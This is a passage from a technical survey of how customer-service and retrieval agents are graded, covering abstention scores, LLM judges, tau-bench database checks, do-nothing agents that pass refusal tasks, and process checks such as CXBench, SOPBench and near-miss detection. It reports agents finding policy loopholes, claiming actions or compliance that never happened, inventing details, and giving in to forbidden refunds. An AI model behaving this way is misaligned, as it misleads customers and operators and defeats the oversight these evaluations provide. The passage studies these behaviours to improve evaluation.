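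The score for a response depends first on whether the documents contain an answer:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} \phi & \text{answer available, agent answers} \\ 0 & \text{answer available, agent abstains} \\ 1 & \text{no answer available, agent abstains} \\ 0 & \text{no answer available, agent answers} \end{cases}$$

Here $\phi$ is the quality of the answer. Without this rule, a measure that rewards overlap with the documents would penalise an honest "I don't know", which shares few words with any passage.

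*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 666 harder tasks and added document collections from banks and telecom companies. In 28% of the tasks, the documents contain no answer or only part of one. The best model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.76 when it received the right passages and 0.65 when it worked from search results. The same LLM judge scored the reference answers at 0.96 and 0.92.

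GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3 handled unanswerable questions fairly well, which no model had done in the 2025 test. This was easier because the prompt included instructions on what to say if they found no answer. All the models did badly on questions that were too vague to answer, even though the prompt included an instruction to ask for clarification. If someone asks "What's the monthly fee?" at a bank with eight business checking accounts, the model should ask which account they mean, but these models tended to pick one meaning and answer that.

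*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses a changing subject, the video game Minecraft, to ensure that some answers are missing from the documents. The agent could search the game's wiki only as it stood on 31 March 2025. The benchmark has 700 questions that this version answers and 300 about content that the wiki documented only later. The researchers also asked the models those 300 questions without any documents, to check for signs that they had learned the answers in training.

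One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct number is 4, but the old wiki doesn't mention the item. Gemma 4 31B answered that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that the item did not exist and so would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, without access to the wiki, gave an invented answer of 8. Only Gemma's reply counts as a correct abstention.

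The table gives averages over 40 configurations of 27 models.

| Access to the wiki | Correct abstentions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to three searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

One search helped with both kinds of question. Letting the model search again barely improved its accuracy and made it less likely to abstain when it should have. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, correctly abstained on a question about a Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching further it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The cause could be the extra text or the prompt to check whether it had enough to answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Agents in τ-Banking often search eight times or more per task, so the experiment is worth repeating on company documents.

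An abstention score means little without the share of answerable questions the agent attempted, because an agent could get a perfect score by never answering anything. Trust-Align 3B, a model trained to abstain, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Whether Qwen's denial should count as a failure depends on what the documents are supposed to cover. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro argue that a missing entry in an old copy of a wiki doesn't prove that something doesn't exist. That is right for a changing game, although the prompt didn't warn the models that newer items might exist. If a company's documents list every product, "we don't offer that card" may be the right answer. An operator should tell the agent whether its documents are complete, and the test should grade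 denials accordingly.

### How reliable automatic checkers are

Most of these figures come from LLM judges, which are good at recognising abstentions. MTRAG's judge was over 97% accurate, and DeclineCraft's matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 responses.

Deciding whether a passage supports a statement is harder. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human assessors on 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages. GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same level (full, partial or no support) in 56% of cases. GPT-4o was more lenient. It found no support in 18% of the pairs, compared with 35% for the assessors. On a separate set of pairs, where the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, agreement was higher, at 72%. Part of that difference may come from assessors deferring to the label.

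To study the disagreements, another person judged 537 of the pairs again and agreed more with GPT-4o (kappa 0.27) than with the original assessors (kappa 0.07). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human labels were therefore not obviously better than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o and the assessors ranked the competing systems in a similar order, so an automatic support score is safer for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular sentence is grounded.

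Some errors come from the program that runs the judge. The scorer in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) received only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. It agreed with two human annotators on only 17 of 50 claims from a system that cited long passages, although the annotators agreed with each other on 94 of 100 claims overall. The scorer found no support for 14 claims that both annotators considered supported. In 13 of those cases, some of the key terms appeared only after the 1,500-character cutoff.

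The choice of judge can also change the result of an altered-document test. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) asked models to write text from data that contradicted what they had learned. The researchers chose Kimi K3 as the judge because it agreed with human annotators. It rated these texts only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than texts written from true data. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the drop was three to four times as large.

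Asking people which answer they prefer doesn't replace checking whether the documents support it. In MTRAG, the automatic faithfulness score, which measures how well the passages support an answer, correlated reasonably well with annotators' ratings of faithfulness but almost not at all (0.01) with which answer they preferred.

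## Grading by the final state of the database

Deciding whether a document supports a sentence takes a reader, and readers disagree. Deciding whether an agent returned the right item does not, because the operator's database holds the answer. τ-bench therefore uses an *outcome check*, which tests the result of a run and ignores the steps that led to it. Yao and colleagues define the reward $r$ for a run as the product of two yes-or-no checks:

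$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}, \qquad r_{\text{action}},\, r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\}$$

$r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the answer key produces. $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of text the key lists. If either is 0, the product is 0, so there is no partial credit.

The key contains a list of actions rather than a finished database. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes how the grader resets the data after the conversation and carries out these actions on it. The grader can then compare the result with the database the agent left.

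### Grading the water bottle return

In Mei Davis's task, returning the water bottle would save her $54.04, while exchanging the pet bed and office chair would save $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle. The key permits one write call, `return_delivered_order_items`, whose arguments are the order (#W2890441), the item (2366567022, the bottle) and the credit card that receives the refund. The agent's messages must also contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64".

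| What the agent does | $r_{\text{action}}$ | $r_{\text{output}}$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle, mentions both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Returns the bottle, mentions only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exchanges the bed and chair, mentions both amounts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle without asking her first, mentions both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent may make any read calls and word its messages in any way, so the same answer key works however the conversation goes.

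Yao and colleagues accepted slow, careful task writing in exchange for fast grading. In their 2024 tests, a retail run cost about 61 cents, 38 for the agent and 23 for the simulated customer, and the grading needed no model. The same final database gets the same grade every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, chose τ-bench partly for this reason, arguing that it eliminates subjectivity in judging outcomes. This is true of the comparison, but whoever wrote the answer key still had to judge what the right final database was.

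### Passing by doing nothing

In one airline task, a customer asks for a refund on a ticket. A competent agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable, and refuses. The answer key therefore contains no write calls, and it contains no required text either. An agent that never replies leaves the database in the same state and gets the same reward.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) measured this with two trivial agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. One agent did nothing, and the other output all the data. The table compares their scores with GPT-4o's scores from the original τ-bench paper.

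| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35% | 61% |

The 38% corresponds to 19 of the 50 airline tasks, and each of those 19 contains a request the agent should refuse. The agent that outputs everything scores slightly higher because some answer keys require text that appears word for word in the database.

Repeating the runs does not expose either agent. The agent that does nothing passes the same 19 tasks every time, so its chance of passing all of $k$ runs (pass^k) is 38% for any $k$. A real agent's chance falls as $k$ grows, so requiring more consistency makes the do-nothing agent look better by comparison.

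Zhu and colleagues describe the flaw as overestimating performance by 38%. That is right for an agent that does nothing, but too high for agents that try to do the job, because many of the customers in these tasks argue and an agent can fail by giving in. GPT-4o must have failed some of the 19 refusal tasks, since passing them all would have given it at least 38%. The main problem is that a pass on one of these tasks is ambiguous, because the agent may have read the rule and kept refusing, or it may have become confused and never reached a write call.

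The text check has similar gaps. If the required string is "4", an agent can pass by mentioning a 24-hour deadline. The check also ignores negation, so "I can't refund the $54.04" contains the required amount. Short strings match however the agent phrases the rest of the sentence, and Zhu and colleagues give τ-bench credit for that, but shorter strings are also easier to produce by accident.

### Repairs for refusal tasks

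On the project page for this work, *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, UIUC Kang Lab announced a patch that stops the empty agent from scoring 38%. But in the public archive of τ-bench results that Liu examined in 2026, the grader still passed tasks with no write calls whenever the agent left the database unchanged.

One fix is to require the agent to give the reason for its refusal. In the refund task, it would have to tell the customer that the ticket is non-refundable. Checking the agent's messages for a required string is a crude test, because an agent could use the word "non-refundable" while promising the refund. A more precise test is a *text assertion*, a written claim about the conversation, such as "the agent explained that the ticket cannot be refunded", which an LLM judge marks as true or false.

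According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), Sierra's March 2026 release added text assertions to the grading of retail tasks, but only 40 of the 114 tasks have any. The airline tasks, where the problem was worst, still rely on the database and the required strings. A customer-service agent that answered every airline request with a polite apology should therefore still pass many of the tasks that call for a refusal. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) describes another benchmark that compares final databases in the same way and has text assertions for only seven tasks. Unlike the database check, text assertions need a judge, which costs money and can be wrong.

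Reporting refusal tasks separately requires no judge. Suppose two agents each pass 30 of the 50 airline tasks. One passes all 19 refusals but only 11 of the other 31 tasks, so it fails most tasks that call for more than a refusal. The other passes 25 of those 31 tasks but only 5 refusals, so it gives in to most customers it should refuse. Both score 60%, but they would worry an operator for very different reasons. Zhu and colleagues also recommend publishing the scores of trivial agents beside the real ones. This takes almost no effort, but the original τ-bench paper did not do it.

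### Acceptable work that fails

A strict comparison with one final database also fails agents that did nothing wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the airline tasks. A customer entitled to three free checked bags books a new flight, and the answer key has no checked bags. An agent that booked the same flight with the three free bags would fail, although both bookings comply with the policy. Zhu and colleagues had credited τ-bench with a single correct final state for each task, so even a careful audit can miss such cases.

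The grading of Claude Opus 4.5 was more contentious. In the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, Anthropic describes airline tasks in which customers wanted to change basic economy flights. To pass, the model had to refuse. It failed because it instead upgraded the customer to a cabin in which the policy allows flight changes and then changed the flight.

Anthropic's engineers describe one such run as "a better solution for the user". The system card describes it more critically, as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the policy. An operator would probably also fail the run. But a fail alone does not show whether the agent misunderstood the rule or found a loophole, and the two problems need different remedies. Here, rewording the policy to rule out every route to a flight change stopped the behaviour, which suggests that the model had understood the original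 text well enough.

Anthropic also ran a version of the airline tasks with this and other problems corrected. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored almost the same on the original tasks, at 70.1% and 70%, but on the corrected tasks Opus scored 87.8% and Sonnet 77.4%. The exact gap deserves some caution because Anthropic made the corrections itself and was grading its own models. Still, wrongly marking runs as failures can clearly hide a difference between agents as well as lower their scores.

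A looser comparison would accept more solutions. The telecom tasks in τ²-Bench use assertions about the end state instead of an exact match, and for most of them it does not matter which actions the agent took. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) passes a run if the agent's changes include all the required ones. An agent that added extra free bags might then pass, but so would one that issued an unauthorised refund on top of the correct change. This rule would be useless on a refusal task, because the list of required changes is empty and an agent that granted the forbidden request would also pass.

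### Runs that the grader never saw

An agent can also do the job and still be marked as failed because the grader never runs. τ-bench grades a conversation only after the simulated customer sends a stop marker or the agent transfers the customer to a human. Liu found that a general-purpose agent on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking, often sent a closing message and quit before either happened, and HAL stored these ungraded runs as failures. The grader had scored only 51% of this agent's runs, compared with 98% for an agent program written for τ-bench.

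A repeatable grader let Liu grade the missing runs from the stored records without calling any model. This raised the general-purpose agent's success rate on the 41 tasks that involve the database from 30% to 43% and eliminated its 13-point deficit against the specialised program.

Most of that gain came from tasks that require no write call, where an unchanged database passes anyway. Tasks that do require one provide better evidence. Their pass rate rose from 28% to 33%, and the agent had made the required change in all 23 newly passing runs. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and now label the agent's published scores as a lower bound.

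When the software carried out the answer key's actions, it also added them to the same list as the agent's own, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's record. Liu found these added actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of those, the agent had made no tool calls, so the complete correct sequence in the record came entirely from the answer key.

### Do write calls decide success?

Cuadron and colleagues used τ-bench runs to ask which actions matter most for success. They compared each run with a successful reference run of the same task and counted how far it differed in the number of write calls and in the number of read calls. If a run has $W$ write calls and $R$ read calls, and the reference has $W^*$ and $R^*$, the differences are

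$$d_{\text{write}} = |W - W^*|, \qquad d_{\text{read}} = |R - R^*|$$

They then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of success $p$ from both differences at once:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, d_{\text{write}} + \beta_2\, d_{\text{read}}$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of success. Each one-call increase in the difference in write calls multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_1}$, the *odds ratio*, and each additional read call multiplies them by $e^{\beta_2}$. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

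| Model and domain | Odds ratio, write calls | Odds ratio, read calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, airline | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, airline | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, retail | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5, retail | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Thinking, retail | 0.45 | 0.98 |

The largest effect was for Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, where one write call too many or too few cut the odds of success by 96%. (The paper's abstract attributes this figure to retail, where the largest cut was 92%.) If the agent would otherwise have succeeded 80% of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. A 96% cut reduces them to 0.16 to 1, a success rate of about 14%. One read call too many or too few leaves the success rate at about 76%. In three of the six rows, the effect of read calls was too small to distinguish from chance.

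Cuadron and colleagues conclude that failures come mainly from errors in write calls, but much of this result follows from how the runs are graded. The grader compares databases, and only write calls can change them, so an extra write call that goes through will nearly always make the final state wrong, while an extra read call cannot. A regression on these grades would show a large gap between write and read calls even if careless reading caused most of the mistakes.

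For instance, an agent that forgets to look up a booking time may then cancel a ticket it should have kept. The missing lookup caused the failure, but the run also has one extra write call, and the regression attributes the failure mostly to that call. The counts also miss errors in what a call contains. An agent that makes the right number of write calls but puts the wrong item in one of them has a difference of zero and still fails. A fairer test would be to have people grade the same runs from the full trace and then repeat the regression.

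The experiments with SABER itself, a safeguard for write calls, are more informative because they change what the agent does. Before each write call, a second model restates the call in plain language and asks the customer to confirm it. SABER also reminds the agent of the relevant rules and trims old material from the conversation. On airline tasks with a corrected answer key, Qwen3-Thinking passed 58.0% of runs without SABER, 68.7% with confirmation and trimming, and 78.7% when the rule reminders were added. More runs ended with the right database, so the way the grader works doesn't undermine this result.

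SABER did not raise every score. GPT-5 scored 77.1% on the original retail tasks without it and 76.5% with it. The customer who gave confirmation was also simulated, and real customers may say yes without reading, as simulated ones sometimes do. Yao and colleagues saw a simulated customer approve the wrong lamp without checking its features.

### What the database does not record

A failing grade does not show how much harm the agent did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. An LLM judge read the traces for inappropriate credits, refunds and upgrades. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally likely to succeed in all of five runs, but customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into a violation about four times as often. With only 13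 tasks, the ratio is rough. The difference would still matter to an operator, because a wrongly refused request is easier to put right later than a wrongly paid refund.

A run can also reach the right outcome and pass even though the agent broke a rule on the way. This is a *false-pass*. When Yao and colleagues introduced the reward, they acknowledged that $r = 1$ is a necessary condition for success but may not be sufficient. For example, the retail policy requires an explicit yes from the customer before a return. If the agent returns Mei Davis's bottle without asking, the run still passes because the database is correct and both amounts are in the messages. Yao and colleagues suggest adding checks in which a language model verifies that the agent followed particular rules, but this would bring back the judge that their database comparison had made unnecessary.

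## Grading the steps the agent took

A grader needs a *process check*, which tests the steps recorded in the trace, to catch a false-pass such as the return of Mei Davis's bottle without her approval. Policies contain many rules about such steps. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) classified requirements such as identifying the customer or getting confirmation as procedural. These made up 67% of the requirements in τ²-Bench's airline policy, 98% in its telecom policy and about 100% in its retail policy.

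In regulated businesses, the law prescribes some of the steps. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such steps, with 20 tasks each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. It gives every run one grade for the outcome and another for the process.

### From a regulation to a verdict

In one banking task, a cash machine paid out $60 but the customer's account shows a withdrawal of $100. The customer reports the error orally. Under Regulation E, the US rules on electronic transfers, a bank may ask for written confirmation of an oral report, but it must tell the customer this and give the address to write to at the time of the report. The bank in this task asks for written confirmation.

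Two agents could file identical disputes, one having given this notice and the other not. The benchmark therefore turns the requirement into a *rule card*, which links a passage of regulation to evidence in the trace:

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Regulation E, 12 CFR § 1005.11(b)(2) |
| When it applies | The report is oral, and the bank requires written confirmation. |
| What the agent must say | That written confirmation is necessary, and where to send it |
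| Evidence in the trace | The agent communicates both facts during the conversation. |
| Criterion | It does so before asking the customer to confirm the draft of the dispute. |

The criterion differs slightly from Regulation E. The draft, a form that the agent fills in and the customer approves, does not appear in the regulation. Yu and colleagues chose the request for approval as a checkpoint because it is easy to find in a trace. An agent would pass if it gave the notice several turns after the customer's report but before showing the draft.

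Fixed checks written in code test the order of events, whether the agent had permission to use a tool, and whether the submitted details match what the customer approved. An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, grades requirements that depend on meaning. For example, the cash-machine task doesn't prescribe exact wording for the notice, so the judge decides whether the agent's message conveyed both facts. For each item on the task's checklist, the judge returns a pass or fail, a severity, and the place in the trace that supports its decision.

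Evidence of what the agent did should come from the trace rather than from the agent's own account. In the handbook tests by Panavas and colleagues, nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken.

A run passes the process check only if every fixed check and every item on the judge's list passes:

$$r_{\text{process}} = r_{\text{rule}} \wedge r_{\text{judge}}$$

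Overall success and a false-pass then follow from the two grades:

$$r_{\text{success}} = r_{\text{outcome}} \wedge r_{\text{process}}, \qquad r_{\text{false-pass}} = r_{\text{outcome}} \wedge \neg\, r_{\text{process}}$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". If an agent files the correct dispute but leaves out the notice, then $r_{\text{outcome}} = 1$ and $r_{\text{process}} = 0$, so the run is a false-pass.

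Yu and colleagues manually extracted 55 obligations from public regulatory texts and merged them into 53 cards. Three software engineers reviewed each card, but no independent legal expert validated the cards. A failed process check therefore means that the agent broke the benchmark's version of a rule, but not necessarily the law.

Writing cards by hand is slow. *Willful Disobedience* describes AgentPex, a tool that Sharma, Barke and Zorn developed at Microsoft. It extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks traces against them automatically. This saves work, but the tool doesn't check any rule it fails to extract.

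### How many successes were false-passes

Seven models attempted each of the 120 tasks once, for 840 runs. They passed the outcome check in 582 runs (69%), but passed both checks in only 116 (14%). The other 466 were false-passes, so 80% of the runs that an outcome-only benchmark would count as successes had failed on procedure.

| Model | Passed outcome | Passed both | False-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
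| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |

The process check changes the ranking. DeepSeek-V4-flash ties for first on outcomes alone but falls to fifth when both checks count. GPT-5.4 rises from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4-mini from last to a tie for third. But many of the gaps are small. GLM-5.1 beats GPT-5.4 by a single run, and only six of the 21 pairwise comparisons are statistically significant.

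The domains differed even more than the models. In banking, 94% of runs reached the right outcome, but 6% passed both checks. In healthcare, only 14% reached the right outcome, so most runs there failed regardless of whether the agent followed the procedure. Telecommunications and utilities had the highest rate of passing both checks, at 26%.

In one insurance run, GPT-5.4-mini had to request a total-loss review, in which the insurer decides whether a damaged item is worth repairing. It read the policy summary, assessed the loss, prepared a draft and recorded the notices that the customer should receive. It then corrected the draft, got the customer's approval for the new version and submitted the right request. A fixed check failed the run because the agent had never verified that the person reporting the loss had the authority to do so. The judge objected that the agent hadn't looked at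 existing claims first and hadn't carried the notices over from the old draft to the new one.

The missing authority check is a serious omission, since the caller could have been anyone. Whether the notices needed repeating after a correction is more debatable. This run fails either way, but in many other runs the judge's objections decided the result. Of the 466 false-passes, 329 (about 71%) failed only because of the judge, 38 only because of the fixed checks, and 99 because of both.

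### How far to trust the judge

To refine the judge, an expert in software engineering graded 120 of GPT-5.4-mini's traces, and Yu and colleagues compared those grades with the judge's:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: pass | 23 | 4 |
| Expert: fail | 10 | 83 |

They agreed on 106 of the 120 traces, or 88.3%. But the expert failed most of the runs, so a judge that failed every run without reading it would still have agreed 77.5% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.69 when calculated from this table, which is good but far from perfect.

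The expert agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 fails (95%) but only 23 of its 33 passes (70%). Overall, the judge passed 27.5% of the runs and the expert passed 22.5%. An overly strict judge therefore probably doesn't explain the high false-pass rate. If anything, these figures suggest that the benchmark misses some violations.

The table also shows how a judge like this distorts reported pass rates. It passed 85.2% of the runs that the expert passed and 10.8% of those that the expert failed. If $p$ is the share of runs that truly follow the procedure, the judge will report a pass rate $q$ of about

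$$q = 0.852\,p + 0.108\,(1-p)$$

If a model followed the procedure in only 5% of runs, the judge would pass about 14.5% of them, and about 70% of those passes would be wrong. The judge's errors also shrink differences between models, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 7. In the full benchmark, the outcome check and the fixed checks remove some wrong passes, so the final scores should be less distorted. Only 18 of GPT-5.4-mini's runs passed everything.

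The judge's true accuracy may be lower than 88.3%, because Yu and colleagues measured it on the same traces they used to improve the judge. The traces also come from a single agent model. Only one expert graded them, so we can't tell how often two experts would have disagreed. That expert applied the benchmark's rules, so the grades can't show whether the rules are a correct interpretation of the law.

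Yu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra regrade 720 of the traces. Its process verdict matched the original judge's in 92% of cases, and the joint pass rate rose only from 13.9% to 14.7%. But a single model's rate could change more than the average. GLM-5.1's rose from 21.7% to 28.3% while GPT-5.4's fell slightly, so GLM-5.1's lead over GPT-5.4 grew from one run to ten.

### A result that came from the grader

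In the default setup, the agent prepares a draft but can't submit it. The customer approves the draft, and the harness submits it if the details match. Yu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in a mode where it had the submission tools and was responsible for getting approval first. Its joint pass rate fell from 20.8% to 0.8%.

This result is weaker evidence against letting agents submit their own work than it first appears, because the grader still had a rule against direct submission. It therefore penalised GPT-5.4 for using tools that the experiment had given it. When Yu and colleagues removed all the checks on the submission mechanism and regraded the runs, the joint pass rate was 18.3%. The remaining difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance.

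The corrected pass rate of 18.3% may be somewhat too high. The checks that Yu and colleagues removed included whether the customer had approved the draft before submission and whether the submitted details matched it. An agent with the power to submit should meet both conditions. When they removed only the rule against direct submission, 7.5% of runs passed. Some of the 13 runs that make up the difference may have lacked proper approval, while others may have failed because the checks didn't suit the new mode. Reading those runs would show why each one failed.

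### Procedures written as code

An LLM judge's verdict is always open to argument. *SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids LLM judges by first writing each standard operating procedure (SOP) as a program. The agent receives the procedure in ordinary language, and the program serves as the answer key. The benchmark has 167 tools in seven customer-service domains and more than 900 test cases.

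Suppose a licensing office may schedule a driving test only if the customer is at least 16, is eligible for the test and has asked for a valid time slot. The generator creates one case in which all the conditions hold, and others in which one fails and the agent should refuse. Procedures can also contain alternatives (a password or a social security number) and chains (first check that the customer has a registered vehicle, then that it has insurance).

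In the first version of the benchmark, *AgentOrca* (2025), a run had to pass three checks:

1. The conditions for every main action, such as scheduling the test, held when the agent took it.
2. The final database matches the one the program produces.
3. The agent made the necessary verification calls before each main action.

The third check is meant to catch guessing. If an agent schedules a test without looking up the customer's age, and the customer happens to be 17, the run passes the first two checks and fails the third. Several tools may be able to verify the same condition, so this check does not require one exact list of calls, as the sequence score in JourneyBench does.

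Eighteen models took the 2025 test. Reasoning models such as o4-mini did best, while other strong models passed 30% to 50% of cases. These scores are now out of date. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment on the same benchmark, which replaced the official prose procedures with pseudo-code, a simplified program text, for six models. The change never significantly lowered scores, and it raised them by up to 16 points where the prose had worked badly. A low process score may therefore reflect a badly written procedure as well as the agent's mistakes.

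Grading with code gives the same result every time, but it only works for requirements that leave clear evidence in the tool calls or the database. For example, code can confirm that an agent looked up an age before scheduling a test, but it can't easily recognise every adequate way of telling a bank customer where to send a letter.

In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies. Code checked 16 of them, and an LLM judge initially helped check the other four, including one that required the customer to explicitly confirm a booking. They trained small models to play customers and look for conversations in which the agent broke a policy. After comparing the grades with human labels, they rescored everything with code alone. The trained customers had exposed violations of 55% of the policies, compared with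 5% for a fixed set of test conversations. An agent can therefore look compliant on a fixed benchmark because few of the tasks give it an occasion to break the rules.

### Corrupt success on the τ-bench tasks

CXBench had process rules from the start. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, added them to an existing benchmark by regrading runs of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They call a run a *corrupt success* if it earns the benchmark's reward but breaks at least one of six requirements:

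- The agent's actions follow the policy.
- Its statements about the policy are true.
- Its claims about what it has done match its tool calls.
- The data it reports match the tool results.
- It respects the customer's stated wishes.
- It answers every direct question or explains why it can't.

Each requirement gets a 1 or a 0 from GPT-5 acting as judge. With $U$ as the original reward and $I_1$ to $I_6$ as the six grades, the new reward is

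$$U' = U \cdot \prod_{j=1}^{6} I_j$$

Three models ran each task four times.

| Model | Retail: original | Retail: all six met | Airline: original | Airline: all six met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. In retail, Mistral Large 3 beat Kimi K2 Thinking on the original score but scored below it on the new one.

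The models made different kinds of mistakes. Kimi mostly misstated the policy or acted against it. Mistral often invented flight details or miscalculated refunds. GPT-5 repeatedly promised an action after the customer confirmed it, then never made the tool call. Such a run can still pass if the answer key doesn't include that action, but the customer is misled about what happened.

The simulated customer also caused some accidental successes. Occasionally it confirmed an action and sent its stop marker in the same message, which ended the run before the agent could act.

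Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. In one error, the judge treated "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. This is good evidence that most of the flagged runs contained a real violation. It doesn't show how many violations the judge missed, because Cao and colleagues read only flagged runs. CXBench's judge missed more violations than it wrongly flagged, so the share of corrupt successes here could be higher than reported. GPT-5 also graded its own runs as well as those of the two other models, and a test with another judge would show whether that helped its results.

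### The right result without the required check

A customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation and says they booked it that morning. The agent cancels it under the 24-hour rule without checking the booking time. The customer was telling the truth, so the cancellation was allowed, but the agent would have done the same for a customer who was lying.

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, at IBM Research, developed a way of finding such runs. They started from ToolGuard, an earlier system that uses language models to translate a policy into *guard code* for each write tool. The guard for cancellations, for example, looks up the reservation and compares its time with the current time. ToolGuard normally runs this code before a call and blocks the call if it breaks the policy. Rabinovich and colleagues ran it after the conversation had ended:

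1. They took a write call from the trace and ran its guard code with the same arguments.
2. Whenever the guard made a read call, they searched the earlier part of the trace for the same information.
3. If the agent had not obtained it through that tool or an equivalent one, they counted the write call as uninformed.

In symbols, let $G(w)$ be the read calls that the guard needs for write call $w$, $E(r)$ the set of calls that provide the same information as $r$, and $P(w)$ the read calls that the agent made before $w$. The write call is uninformed if

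$$\exists\, r \in G(w): \; E(r) \cap P(w) = \varnothing$$

that is, if at least one necessary piece of information never appeared in a tool result. What the customer said doesn't count. A *near-miss* is a run that contains an uninformed write call and still ends in the correct database state.

Six models ran a corrected version of the 50 airline tasks four times each. The third column gives near-misses as a share of all runs with a write call, as Rabinovich and colleagues report them. The last column gives near-misses divided by the number of successful runs.

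| Model | Policy violations, all runs | Near-misses, runs with a write call | Near-misses, successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 chat | 12.0% | 17.3% | 16% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.5% | 14.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 14.0% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.0% | 12.1% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18.2% | 8.6% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.7% | 8.4% | 16% |

GPT-5 chat broke the policy least often but had the most near-misses. An operator who looked only at violations would have thought it the most careful of the six.

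The check that agents skipped most often was whether a flight's status was "available", which the policy requires before they move a customer onto it. This finding needs some caution because the original benchmark had no dedicated tool for looking up a flight's status, and Rabinovich and colleagues added one. Their method also accepts a flight search, which can supply the same information. Still, the near-miss rate depends partly on which read tools an agent has and which of them the grader considers equivalent.

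The measured rate of near-misses also depends on the program that searches the trace. One of the researchers read about 400 runs by hand and found near-misses in 7% of them. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same results. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near-miss, but it raised so many false alarms that the rate would have been 17% for one agent and 20% for the other. Rabinovich and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4's code for all their results. That was sensible, though they chose the code and measured its accuracy on the same runs, which contained only about 28 near-misses.

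A search like this shows whether the agent had the information, but not whether it used it. Panavas and colleagues describe one failure pattern in which an agent performs a check and then ignores the result. If the agent then made a write call, the call would still count as informed. The method also cannot assess steps where the agent makes no write call. Kang and colleagues point out that much of the procedure in telecom support consists of diagnosing a fault, instructing the customer and verifying the repair.

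### Whether one missed step should fail a run

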